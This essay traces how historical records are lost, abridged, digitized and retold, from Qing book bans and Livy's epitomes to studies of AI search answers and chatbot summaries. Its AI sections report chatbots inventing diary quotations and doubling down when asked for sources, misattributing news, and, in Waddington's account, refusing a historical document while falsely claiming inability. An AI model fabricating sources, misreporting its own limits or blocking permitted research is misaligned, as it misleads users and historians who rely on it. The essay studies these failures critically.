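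The ban also affected books that people had not yet written. Bai and colleagues compared 50 subject categories using a catalogue of about 161,000 books from the 1660s to the 1940s. The more books the censors had banned in a category, the fewer new titles appeared in it over the next seven decades. When the banned share of a category was 16 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the number of titles fell by about 18%. Chronicles, imperial documents, military strategy and religion were among the most affected categories. Publication in these categories recovered from the 1840s onward, as wars and rebellions weakened the state. The pattern was similar whether or not the banned books had survived, which suggests that fear limited publishing more than a shortage of texts did.

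The catalogue contains only books that survive, so if people were more likely to throw away books on dangerous subjects, fewer would appear in it even if publishers had printed just as many. Bai and colleagues checked a related kind of loss, missing editions of books that survive in other editions, and found no systematic link to censorship. They also point to the later recovery, but that is weaker evidence because a book printed in 1860 could not have been thrown away in the 1780s. They accept that poorer survival may account for some of the decline.

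### The newspapers that went online

Digitization is another round of selection, and it can change which records historians use even when nobody destroys any records. In 2002, two Canadian newspapers, the *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail*, became searchable online, with issues going back to the nineteenth century. To find out whether this had affected his colleagues' research, the historian Ian Milligan (2013), in *Illusionary Order*, downloaded 1,025 doctoral dissertations on Canadian history from 1997 to 2010 and wrote a program to count how often each one named various newspapers.

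The *Star* appeared 74 times in 67 dissertations in 1998 and 753 times in 69 dissertations in 2010. Mentions of the *Globe and Mail* rose from 58 to 708. Neither the *Montreal Gazette* nor the *Toronto Telegram* had a comparable database. Mentions of the *Gazette* rose only from 136 to 162, and mentions of the *Telegram* fell from 31 to 19. The *Gazette* was the most cited of the four in 1998, but by 2010 it was far behind the two digitized papers.

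A single dissertation about newspapers can distort such a count. In 2008, one contained more than half of all mentions of the *Globe*. Milligan therefore also calculated yearly averages without the most extreme dissertations and still found the rise. Part of the rise came from new users, as the share of dissertations that mentioned the *Globe* at least once grew from 28% in 1997–2002 to 42% in 2005–2010, and the *Star*'s share grew from 18.5% to 33%. But most of it came from historians who used these papers much more heavily than before.

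The databases were probably not the only cause. The national archives cut back some services for visitors, and universities pressed students to finish faster. Both changes made sources available from home more attractive. Milligan also found no clear change in the broad subjects of the dissertations. Students seem to have kept asking much the same kinds of questions but answered them more often from two Toronto newspapers. A historian writing about Canada as a whole therefore risks describing how it looked from Toronto.

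Keyword searching further limits which articles people find in the digitized papers. In comparable newspaper projects of the time, OCR got 80–90% of the main text right. Early OCR software often failed to rejoin words hyphenated across two lines. An article can therefore be online, with a clear image of the page, and still never come up in a search, though someone looking through the microfilm might have noticed it.

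None of this harmed the *Gazette*, which historians could still read on microfilm. This is what Aleida Assmann meant by forgetting through neglect.

### A diary that chatbots had not read

AI systems can't use records that haven't been digitized, because a language model can learn only from digital text and retrieval can fetch only documents that a search engine or database has indexed. A historian who can't find a source usually knows that something is missing, but an AI system may answer anyway.

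*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a small test of this. Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, gives students a paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl identified as Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in Japanese in 2019. Sand translated the paragraph, which is not available online. In spring 2026, a strange misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether an AI system had obtained the translation. Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko S. had said in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured from Japan in July 1944.

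Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside during the battle, going to school and working in an aircraft factory. On 20 August 1944, she wrote an entry about a newspaper story on Japanese civilians who had killed themselves at the end of the fighting. The story had come from the American press, and Japanese newspapers had exaggerated it. She ended the entry by hoping to be as strong as the women who had died. Sand uses it to show students how news reached people in wartime Japan and how it affected their thinking.

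The chatbots answered as follows:

- **Gemini Pro** said that Setsuko was a typist for a company on Saipan. It described her watching American ships fill the horizon and moving from pride and duty to disillusionment. According to Gemini, her diary began with the words "Now begins our cave life."
- **ChatGPT** produced several lines of invented quotation and called the diary "one of the most frequently cited".
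- **DeepSeek** replied that it knew of no well-known or verifiable sources about such a diary.

When Sand asked Gemini and ChatGPT for their sources, both added to what they had made up.

Sand traced the sentence about cave life to the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular online accounts of the battle repeatedly quote. The question had mentioned only a Japanese woman's name, a diary and Saipan. She could have been a settler in the 1920s or a tourist in the 1980s. But most English-language writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so Gemini placed her in it. Sand calls this the "lowest common denominator" problem, meaning that AI systems rely on the most popular sources and leave out less common voices.

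Texts about Saipan are also spread across its history about as unequally as French manuscripts were across French romances. The soldier's sentence is on many web pages and Setsuko's paragraph is on none, so a language model is far more likely to produce something like the soldier's. The invented diary was more conventional than the real one. Its narrator was an eyewitness who loses faith in the war, whereas the real diarist was a schoolgirl who read about the battle in a newspaper and became more patriotic.

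Sand is reluctant to generalize from one question about one diary. Chatbots can give different answers when a question is repeated or reworded, or when they search the web first. The question also assumed that the diary existed and discussed Saipan, which may have led the chatbots to assume the same. Sand suspects that invention is built into the design of generative AI, but DeepSeek's answer shows that a chatbot can at least sometimes respond that it lacks the information.

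The test also doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the diary being offline, because Sand did not report asking about a similar diary that is online. Chatbots might invent quotations from such a diary too. A better test would ask every system the same questions about several dozen wartime diaries, half of them digitized, and repeat each question several times. If the systems invented much more about the undigitized diaries, and the inventions kept resembling the same few popular accounts, Sand's explanation would be much stronger.

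## When a summary takes the place of its source

A record can survive, and even be available online, but go unread because people are content with a summary. *Displacement* happens when people use a summary where they would otherwise have used its source, whether or not the summary is accurate. *Distortion* happens when the summary misrepresents the source.

A summary can displace its source without distorting it, and the reverse is also possible. If a law student reads a fair two-page account of a trial and never the court record, the account has displaced the record, but the student has learned nothing false. A careless newspaper summary distorts a speech, but people who were in the hall can recognize the errors. Displacement and distortion do the most damage together, because someone who has only the summary can't see what is wrong with it.

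### Abridged histories and a law book

The Roman historian Livy, who wrote under the emperor Augustus, wrote a history of Rome in 142 books. Each book was one papyrus roll, roughly fifty or sixty printed pages. Only 35 survive, Books 1–10 and 21–45, some with gaps. For most of the others, historians rely on the *Periochae*, short summaries by an unknown writer, probably of the fourth century. They cover every book except 136 and 137, some in a page and some in a few lines.

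The *Periochae* summarize the surviving books of Livy's history as well as the lost ones, so historians can check them against the originals. The summary of Book 22 correctly reports that Hannibal's march through the marshes of central Italy took four days and three nights and that he lost an eye. But it leaves out Livy's explanation of why he trusts one casualty figure for the battle of Lake Trasimene, which came from a Roman who lived through the war, over the much higher figures of other writers. A historian who had only the summary could not tell how good Livy's evidence was.

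Pompeius Trogus, a contemporary of Livy, wrote 44 books on the world outside Rome, with Macedon at the centre. His text is lost, and we know it mainly through an *epitome*, an ancient or medieval abridgement of a longer work, by Justin. Scholars place Justin anywhere from the second century to the fourth. In his preface he says that he left out whatever was neither enjoyable to learn nor useful as a moral example. That was reasonable for his readers, but it makes it harder for historians now to learn how the Parthians governed. A separate list of the contents of Trogus's books also survives, so historians can see some of what Justin left out.

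The *Digest* of the emperor Justinian went further, because it replaced its sources by law. In 530 Justinian told his minister Tribonian to reduce the writings of the Roman jurists to a single work. Tribonian and sixteen other lawyers finished in three years. By Justinian's account, they read nearly 2,000 books containing three million lines and kept about 150,000. He then forbade anyone to compare the new text with the old ones or to quote the old ones in court. A lawyer who did so would be guilty of forgery, as would the judge who let him.

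The *Digest* is more an anthology than a summary, made up of excerpts that are each headed with the name of the jurist and the work it came from. But Justinian had told the compilers to correct whatever was out of date, and they did so without marking the changes. Scholars can detect some of these changes from texts that survived elsewhere, such as the *Institutes* of the jurist Gaius, which Barthold Niebuhr found in Verona in 1816 under a later text on reused parchment. Classical jurists had discussed *mancipatio*, an old ceremony for transferring property with bronze and scales. It was obsolete by Justinian's day, so the compilers replaced it with ordinary delivery. This update helped judges in 533 but distorts the record for historians, and the ban on comparison would have kept anyone from noticing.

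### Did the epitomes destroy the originals?

In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), Francis Bacon called epitomes, or summaries, the "corruptions and moths of history" and blamed them for eating away many excellent works. This is plausible, because once a short version was available, fewer people would pay to have all 142 books of Livy's history of Rome copied.

Livy's case only weakly supports the idea that summaries cause their sources to be lost. The *Periochae* cover the surviving books as well as the lost ones, so they can't explain why Book 21 survived and Book 11 did not. Scribes copied Livy in sets of ten books, and the chance survival of particular sets explains the pattern better. The full text also lasted a long time alongside shorter versions. An abridged Livy may have been on sale in the 80s CE, when the poet Martial wrote a couplet about huge Livy squeezed onto small skins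 (though he may have meant a complete copy on parchment). In the 490s Pope Gelasius still cited a book that is now lost.

Valerius Maximus's collection of historical anecdotes was abridged twice in late antiquity, yet the full version survives in hundreds of manuscripts. Asinius Pollio's history of the Roman civil wars is lost, even though it has no known abridgement.

The opposing view is that epitomes saved part of what would have disappeared anyway. Justinian's own decree offers some evidence for this, since it says that Tribonian supplied many of the old law books himself and that even learned men had never heard of some of them. Those books were already close to being lost. Without the *Digest* we would probably have very little of Ulpian, the jurist who wrote about two-fifths of it.

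The surviving cases can't settle whether epitomes caused the loss of longer works, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Long works were expensive to copy, so they were more likely both to be abridged and to be lost. Abridged works would therefore have a poor survival rate even if epitomes did no harm. A fair test would compare works of similar length with and without epitomes, but the length of most lost works is unknown. From the evidence available, I think epitomes are very unlikely to have been the main cause of these losses, but they probably reduced demand for the full works.

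### What a summary can and cannot contain

Information theory sets a limit on summaries of this kind. Let X be what happened, Y a source and Z a summary of that source. *Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The *data processing inequality* is:

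I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

In words, if Z is made only from Y, and Y only from X, then Z tells no more about X than Y does.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Split what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways: I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z). The bar means "for someone who already has".
2. I(X; Z | Y) is what the summary adds for someone who already has the source. Since Z comes only from Y, this is zero.
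3. I(X; Y | Z) is what the source adds for someone who already has the summary. It can be zero but never negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

Suppose a battle was equally likely to have happened in any of the four seasons. Knowing the season then gives two bits of information. A chronicler records only whether the battle was in the warm or the cold half of the year, which gives one bit, and no summary of that chronicle can recover the season. If the summarizer gets the half wrong one time in ten, the reader gets about 0.53 bits. If someone then summarizes that summary with the same error rate, about 0.32 bits remain.

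A summary can keep everything that matters to a particular question. Vote totals, for example, show who won an election as well as the ballots do. The inequality also concerns how much information a text contains, not how much a reader takes in. Most people will learn more from a one-page summary of Livy's story than from sixty pages they never finish.

Language models don't meet the inequality's condition, because a model that summarizes a document also draws on what it learned in training (W). Z therefore depends on both Y and W. The only remaining limit is I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, W), so the summary can contain more information about the event than the document did. If a bad scan gives the year of Halbwachs's death as 1845, a model may correctly write 1945. But W can also contaminate a summary, as the soldier's line about cave life contaminated Gemini's account of Setsuko's diary.

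Human abridgers did this too. In the eleventh century the monk John Xiphilinus abridged Cassius Dio's Roman history. When he reached a sudden rainstorm that had saved Marcus Aurelius's army, he accused Dio of hiding the truth and, following Christian legend, credited the prayers of Christian soldiers. But he gave Dio's version first and said he disagreed with it, so a reader can tell the two apart. A language model usually blends material from its training with the text it has just read and doesn't mark which is which.

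### How often people open the sources

AI answers can displace their sources only if people stop at the answer. Several studies have measured how often people do this, but none separates questions about the past from other questions.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They opened a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Pew Research Center's earlier account of the same data, *Google users are less likely to click on links*, reports that the typical overview was 67 words long.

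The comparison could mislead because questions trigger more overviews than other searches do, and a question may need only a short answer. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues accounted for each search's wording and each user's habits, but they make no claim about its cause. They also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced overviews, and Google may have answered some differently by then.

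Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided these problems with an experiment. They had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that would normally bring up an overview, people made 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search without the overview and 0.38 with it. Agarwal and Sen first reported this as a drop of 38%, then revised it to 39.8% in an article for ProMarket. The people without overviews were no less satisfied with their searches.

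The two studies differ greatly on how often people click, probably partly because Agarwal and Sen recruited active desktop users and averaged all their clicks, while Chapekis and colleagues looked only at the next page a person visited. The studies agree much more closely on the size of the drop.

Many searches lead to no click on a result even when no AI answer appears. In the Pew data, people went to another Google page or left for a different site without clicking a result after about two-thirds of all searches, whether or not they had seen an overview.

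The effect looks smaller for encyclopedia articles. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not bring them to Germany or France that year. From May to December, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect on searches that showed an overview must be larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States and most searches at that time produced no overview. Wikipedia is itself a summary, so in these cases one summary displaced another. A reader who skips the article also loses its footnotes, which might have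 led to a primary source.

People report far more clicking than trackers record. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. The surveys cover different people from the Pew panel, but that can hardly explain the gap between a third and 1%. Surveys are therefore a poor guide to how often people check an answer, though they may still help to compare products. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports an Ipsos study for a British publishers' association, which has a stake in the result. In it, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% of people shown a Google search with an overview.

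According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), people who click through from chatbots are more likely than those who click through from search engines or social media to want to verify the news or learn about its source. The Decoder gives the shares as 44% and 43%. Chatbots attract unusually keen followers of the news, so this may change as other people start using them.

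The best evidence on history specifically concerns the Holocaust. In 2025, Mykola Makhortykh, who studies how algorithms affect memory, and Victoria Vziatysheva surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Germany. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports that 18.6% of the Americans and 12.7% of the Germans had used chatbots for information about the Holocaust. Memorials and archives have put more good material online than ever, but a chatbot user can get an answer without visiting any of it. Makhortykh fears that this could eventually make the institutions' online presence obsolete.

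The survey doesn't show what these people would have done otherwise. Some might have gone to a memorial's website, and others might have read nothing, much as some of Justin's readers could never have obtained all 44 books of Trogus. Makhortykh also thinks AI systems could send people to the institutions if developers designed them to. Researchers could test this fairly easily by comparing how many visitors reach a memorial's site from chatbots that display its links differently.

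### How often AI answers misreport their sources

The largest study by human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of four assistants 30 news questions in 14 languages, with instructions to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

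| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing issues, such as a missing link or a claim that the linked page didn't support, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Gemini's sourcing problems also raised the average. The judges worked for the organizations whose reporting they were checking. Knowing the material well helped them catch errors but may have made them strict.

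When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comedy segment from the station as if it were news. It also added words to the quotation and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of it. The Radio France journalist caught this by checking the transcript, which few ordinary users would do.

The assistants did better on simple, settled facts. When asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 9% of their answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48% when asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Questions about the distant past might therefore produce fewer errors than questions about the news, at least where historians agree.

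All four products have since moved to newer models. The share of BBC-related answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and this one. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event in July 2026, still gave the figures from October 2025.

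A newer study used a different method. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. Software divided the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each claim with the pages that the overview cited. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of them:

- No cited page mentioned the claim (7.0%).
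- A cited page contradicted it (2.7%).
- The cited pages disagreed with one another (1.4%).

The true rate could be lower. The software couldn't read social media posts or videos, and if those supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the software reached the page.

Errors look much rarer when counted per claim than per answer. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so 58% of them included at least one unsupported claim, even though 89% of all claims had support. Overviews that used more reliable sources were not noticeably more faithful to them, which suggests that choosing better pages alone won't fix the problem.

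The 7% of claims that no cited page mentioned are what we would expect if a model added knowledge from its training. Some may well be true, but Xu and colleagues checked claims only against the cited pages, so their figures don't distinguish true additions from false ones. For the 2.7%, the evidence against the claim was one click away, on a page the overview cited.

### Conclusions that grow broader

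A summary can contain no invented fact and still claim too much. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten language models on abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They compared 4,900 summaries with the originals, looking for three kinds of change:

- A finding about the people in a study became a statement about people in general.
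- The past tense became the present, so that "the drug reduced symptoms" turned into "the drug reduces symptoms".
- A description of results became a recommendation.

The worst performers, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. On medical articles that human experts had also summarized, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain broad generalizations. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralize more, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Developers have since replaced all ten models, so the percentages are out of date and the trend may not have continued.

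The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found something similar in more recent chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current.

Historical writing is full of the qualifications that such summaries drop. If a historian finds that bread prices rose in three Norfolk parishes in the 1790s, that does not show that bread prices rose in England, but a summary could make that claim using only words from the historian's own page.

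### Passing a text along a chain

If one summary can broaden a claim, a summary of a summary might broaden it further. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this in people. In *Remembering* (1932), he described having someone read a story and then write it down from memory. The next person read that version and did the same.

The best-known story Bartlett used was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale from the Pacific Northwest. With each retelling it grew shorter and more like an English story. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the ghosts tended to disappear. Bartlett concluded that people fit what they read into patterns they already know. Halbwachs had argued something similar about groups.

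In *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran chains of this kind with an early version of ChatGPT. They took stories from earlier experiments on people and had the model summarize each one, then summarize its own summary, for three steps. Like the human participants, the model was more likely to keep threats, bad news, social information and details that matched gender stereotypes. It presumably picked up these preferences from human writing.

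Longer chains produced larger changes. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez and colleagues passed texts through 50 steps, using models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. They tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were. Texts that started out very different often drifted towards similar values, especially when the instruction was loose ("continue this") rather than tight ("rephrase this"). *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), by Amr Mohamed and colleagues, had small open models repeatedly translate English texts into another language and back. Factual errors built up, especially with languages unlike English, but stricter instructions and less random word choice reduced them.

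These models, too, are obsolete, and few real documents go through 50 rewrites. The comparison with Bartlett is also limited, because his participants wrote from memory, whereas a language model has the whole previous version in its input. Its changes come from how it selects and rephrases the text, not from forgetting, which is why instructions make such a difference.

Errors build up along a chain of retellings only when each one starts from the one before. Anyone who goes back to the original can discard all the errors at once, as the Radio France journalist did with the transcript. AI systems with retrieval can do this too, if the page they fetch is the source and not another retelling.

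## Fixed texts and texts that keep changing

People who check a retelling against its source assume that the source's wording hasn't changed. They are relying on *fixity*, which a record has if its content is the same each time someone consults it. An inscription in stone has a great deal of fixity and a rumour has almost none. Archivists check a digital file's fixity by computing a checksum, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if even one letter of the file does.

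A fixed record can still be wrong. If a mason carves the wrong birth year on a gravestone, the error will still be there two centuries later. But if the family has since begun to give a different year, a visitor can see that the two disagree. Without an earlier version to compare with the latest one, people can't tell whether a record has changed.

### Seven sons who became five

Societies without writing had few earlier versions of their history to consult. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt argued that such societies keep adjusting their account of the past to fit the present. They called this process *homeostatic*, a term from physiology for how a body keeps its condition steady. People remember what still matters in their dealings with one another and forget the rest, so the account can change without anyone lying.

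Their best-known example comes from Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. According to its founding story, Ndewura Jakpa came down from the bend of the Niger in search of gold, conquered the people he found and made his sons rulers of the territorial divisions. The chiefs of those divisions then took turns ruling the whole state. In the version first written down, around 1900, Jakpa had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become the overall ruler. At about that time two of the divisions disappeared. One lost its independence to a neighbour because its rulers had supported an invader, and British boundary changes removed the other. In the version told sixty years later, Jakpa had five sons, and the founders of the two missing divisions were no longer mentioned.

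There are only two recordings, and Goody's evidence comes from his unpublished field notes. Different tellers might have given different numbers in either period. Still, both numbers match the political map of their time, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. A footnote adds that the chiefs of some other divisions, who could never become overall ruler, also claimed descent from Jakpa's sons, though the usual telling left them out. So even the list of seven was probably never a simple record of Jakpa's children.

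The Tiv of Nigeria recited genealogies about twelve generations deep and used them in court to argue over who owed what to whom. Early British administrators wrote these genealogies down for their successors, who were still using them forty years later while the Tiv insisted the records were wrong. The officials had taken as fact a record of what Tiv people said on the day someone took notes, after generations of earlier adjustment. A genealogy grows with every birth, so people have to drop some names if it is to keep describing a group of roughly constant size. The anthropologist J. A. Barnes called this "structural amnesia".

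Goody and Watt allowed for exceptions. Set forms of speech, ritual recital, drumming and professional remembrancers can protect part of a tradition from the pressures of the present. Rwanda's ritual specialists were such remembrancers.

### Stories of a drowned coast

Some researchers think spoken traditions in Australia have preserved memories of real events for more than seven thousand years. Nunn and Reid (2016), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, gathered stories from 21 places around the continent about the sea covering land that people had once used. The sea rose a long way after the last ice age and reached roughly its present level around Australia about 7,000 years ago.

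In one story from the south coast, an ancestor called Ngurunduri pursues two wives who have run away from him. He catches sight of them crossing to Kangaroo Island, in most versions along a line of boulders, and in his fury he makes the sea rise. The women drown and turn into the small islands now called The Pages. Nunn and Reid date a story like this in three steps:

1. They work out what the place must have been like for the story to be true. Here, people without boats could get across the strait.
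2. They use a depth chart to find how much lower the sea would have to be. For this strait, it is 32 to 35 metres.
3. They look up when the sea last stood that low, using geologists' reconstruction of past sea levels. The answer is between about 10,100 and 10,950 years ago.

Most of the dates they obtain fall between roughly 7,000 and 13,000 years ago. By comparison, most scholars think spoken memories of a particular event or person last 500 to 800 years at most.

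Nunn and Reid rely most on the agreement between stories from places thousands of kilometres apart. They know of no Aboriginal story in which the sea falls and exposes new land. They also describe a way of checking stories that might keep them accurate. A man teaches his children the stories of his country, and his sister's children must judge whether his son has learned them properly. They caution that a custom observed today may not have existed thousands of years ago.

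The archaeologist Peter Hiscock rejects the view that Aboriginal tradition was conservative. In *Mysticism and reality in Aboriginal myth* (2020), he argues that myths were often short-lived. Men of high standing competed for rights over new myths and rituals, made new stories by recombining themes from dreams and older myths, and kept the ones that audiences liked. This turnover would help stories stay accurate about things like current food supplies, but would make it hard for any one story to last seven thousand years. The disagreement extends well beyond Australia. In *Transmission's end*, Ballard describes a dispute between "geomythologists", who find ancient natural events in oral traditions, and sceptical historians such as David Henige.

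The Long Now Foundation's *10000 years of oral narrative* also mentions the possibility that separate groups invented similar stories, or that one story spread across the continent and people adapted it to each place. Some stories may refer to more recent floods. Port Phillip Bay, beside Melbourne, seems to have dried out between 2,800 and 1,000 years ago after sediment blocked its entrance, so people could have hunted there long after the ice age. Nunn and Reid accept that possibility for this bay and for two inlets in the south-west, Oyster Harbour and Bremer Bay. They class the story of two islands off Queensland, Moreton and North Stradbroke, as recent. They also raise the problem that people can invent stories to explain a landscape. Some Aboriginal stories attribute craters to falling meteors, although the craters formed long before anyone lived in Australia.

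The dating method can't settle this, because it assumes that the story is a memory and then calculates how old the memory would have to be. The match between a story and its coast is also weak evidence on its own. Goody and Watt would expect a story to fit the present, and the strait and The Pages are still there for any storyteller to explain. People would have had no reason to change such a story, unlike the Gonja, who changed theirs after losing two divisions, but someone could also have invented it fairly recently. Details that nobody could guess from the shore would be better evidence. In one account of Spencer Gulf, for example, the drowned land was a valley with a line of freshwater lagoons, and scientists could look for traces of those lagoons in the sea floor.

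Confident delivery is not evidence of accuracy either. In a 2023 essay, Nunn recalled an evening in Fiji when Maikeli Rasese recited the history of his island until two in the morning, as fluently as if he were reading it. A reader commenting on the extracts in Language Log's *The tyranny of literacy* (2025) pointed out that people who describe such recitals usually praise their fluency and detail without checking their accuracy, and suggested hearing the same recital again a decade or two later. Lord's second recording of Zogić, the Novi Pazar singer, was a test of this kind. But even a perfect result over twenty years would be weak evidence of accuracy over seven thousand. The Australian stories may contain very old memories, and the case looks strongest for stories about the deeper straits, because no recent local flood can explain them. But nobody has shown that the wording or the plot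 stayed fixed for all that time.

### Did printing make texts fixed?

Writing gave people a text to check other versions against, but scribes introduced new mistakes every time they copied it. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the press ended this gradual buildup of errors. A printer set the type once and printed hundreds of nearly identical copies. Scholars in different cities could then discuss the same line on the same page, and each new edition could start from a corrected copy of the last.

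Eisenstein drew much of her evidence from what readers did with printed books. Printers began to issue lists of errata, which are useful only if the mistake is in the same place in every copy. Abraham Ortelius, who published a world atlas in Antwerp in 1570, received corrections and new maps from readers across Europe and put them into later editions. A student could now own two sets of astronomical tables and test them against the sky. Eisenstein's example is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who in 1563, aged sixteen, watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close together and compared the date with the predictions in both sets. One was off by about a month and the other by several days.

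The British historian Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that she had credited the press with something people had to achieve. His evidence comes mainly from the London book trade of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. Printers corrected pages in the middle of a run and bound the uncorrected sheets along with the corrected ones, so surviving copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 differ from one another. Pirates published unauthorized editions, sometimes with false names and dates on the title page. Johns also used the example of the astronomer Tycho, who as an adult set up his own press and paper mill on the island of Hven, which freed him from relying on ordinary printers.

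Johns argues that a book became reliable only when people had reasons to treat it as reliable. The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who had the right to print each work. It also sent officers to search printing houses. The Royal Society recorded the dates on which its members reported discoveries and chose its own printers. Buyers learned which booksellers to trust.

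Printing did not prevent a quarrel over the star catalogue of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published his observations against his wishes, in a version he considered badly corrupted. Flamsteed later obtained about 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their pages. The edition he wanted came out in 1725, after his death. A buyer could not have told which edition to trust from the physical books alone.

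Eisenstein and Johns reached different views partly because she compared early printed books with manuscripts, while he compared them with today's standardized books. Her claim holds up well as a comparison, since the variants in the First Folio are mostly small and two manuscripts of a medieval romance may differ much more. Johns is right that readers can't tell whom to trust just because copies are uniform. Flamsteed's bonfire supports a little of each view. Printing had multiplied a text its author rejected, but it had also put about a hundred copies beyond his reach, so historians can still compare the two editions.

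### The same question, asked again

An AI answer is fixed once somebody saves it. But when the next person asks the same question, the system composes a new answer, which may differ for several reasons.

An AI model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has altered the system, because it usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose it gives the right year for a treaty with a probability of 80% and one wrong year with a probability of 20%. If two people ask, the probability that they get different years is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or about one in three. Someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing the wrong year at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). If the model uses retrieval, its search may also return different pages. Earlier remarks in the conversation affect the answer too, and the company replaces the model from time to time.

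Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, describes such changes in *The Presence of Absence* (2026). She asked ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, had come out. The answer named Julius Streicher as the author. Waddington replied that Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer the author, and ChatGPT corrected itself. In the same session it referred her to a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. She looked it up and found the entry. In a later session ChatGPT told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to a "scholarly resource" that was actually a neo-Nazi edition.

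Waddington could reject the denial because the diary still contained the entry. A student with only the second session would have had no reason to look.

From sessions with seven AI systems, Waddington proposes four types of failure:

- **Structural absence** is the omission of something well documented. In June 2025, four leading models explained forest management in detail and left out Indigenous methods entirely. A newer model did the same in March 2026.
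- **Governed suppression** is a refusal that the system presents as an inability. One system identified the title and date of a record of Hitler's conference with his commanders in November 1939, then stopped and claimed that it could not process the document.
- **Representational distortion** is a wrong account of material that the system does have. Asked about an antisemitic election poster, one described caricatures of Jewish politicians as idealized "Aryans".
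- **Epistemic instability** covers invented or shifting answers, including a system's explanations of its own behaviour. ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier in 1940 but agreed to draw one in 1941, and explained that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

Only the last type is mainly about whether a text stays fixed, and it isn't clearly defined. Waddington also includes in it a passage from *Mein Kampf* that Gemini attributed to the military writer Liddell Hart, although a single false attribution could just as well count as distortion. The forest answers had the opposite problem. They had the same gap nine months apart, so asking again is a poor test of whether an answer is complete. Waddington gives examples but no rates, so her typology helps people recognize failures but not judge how common each one is.

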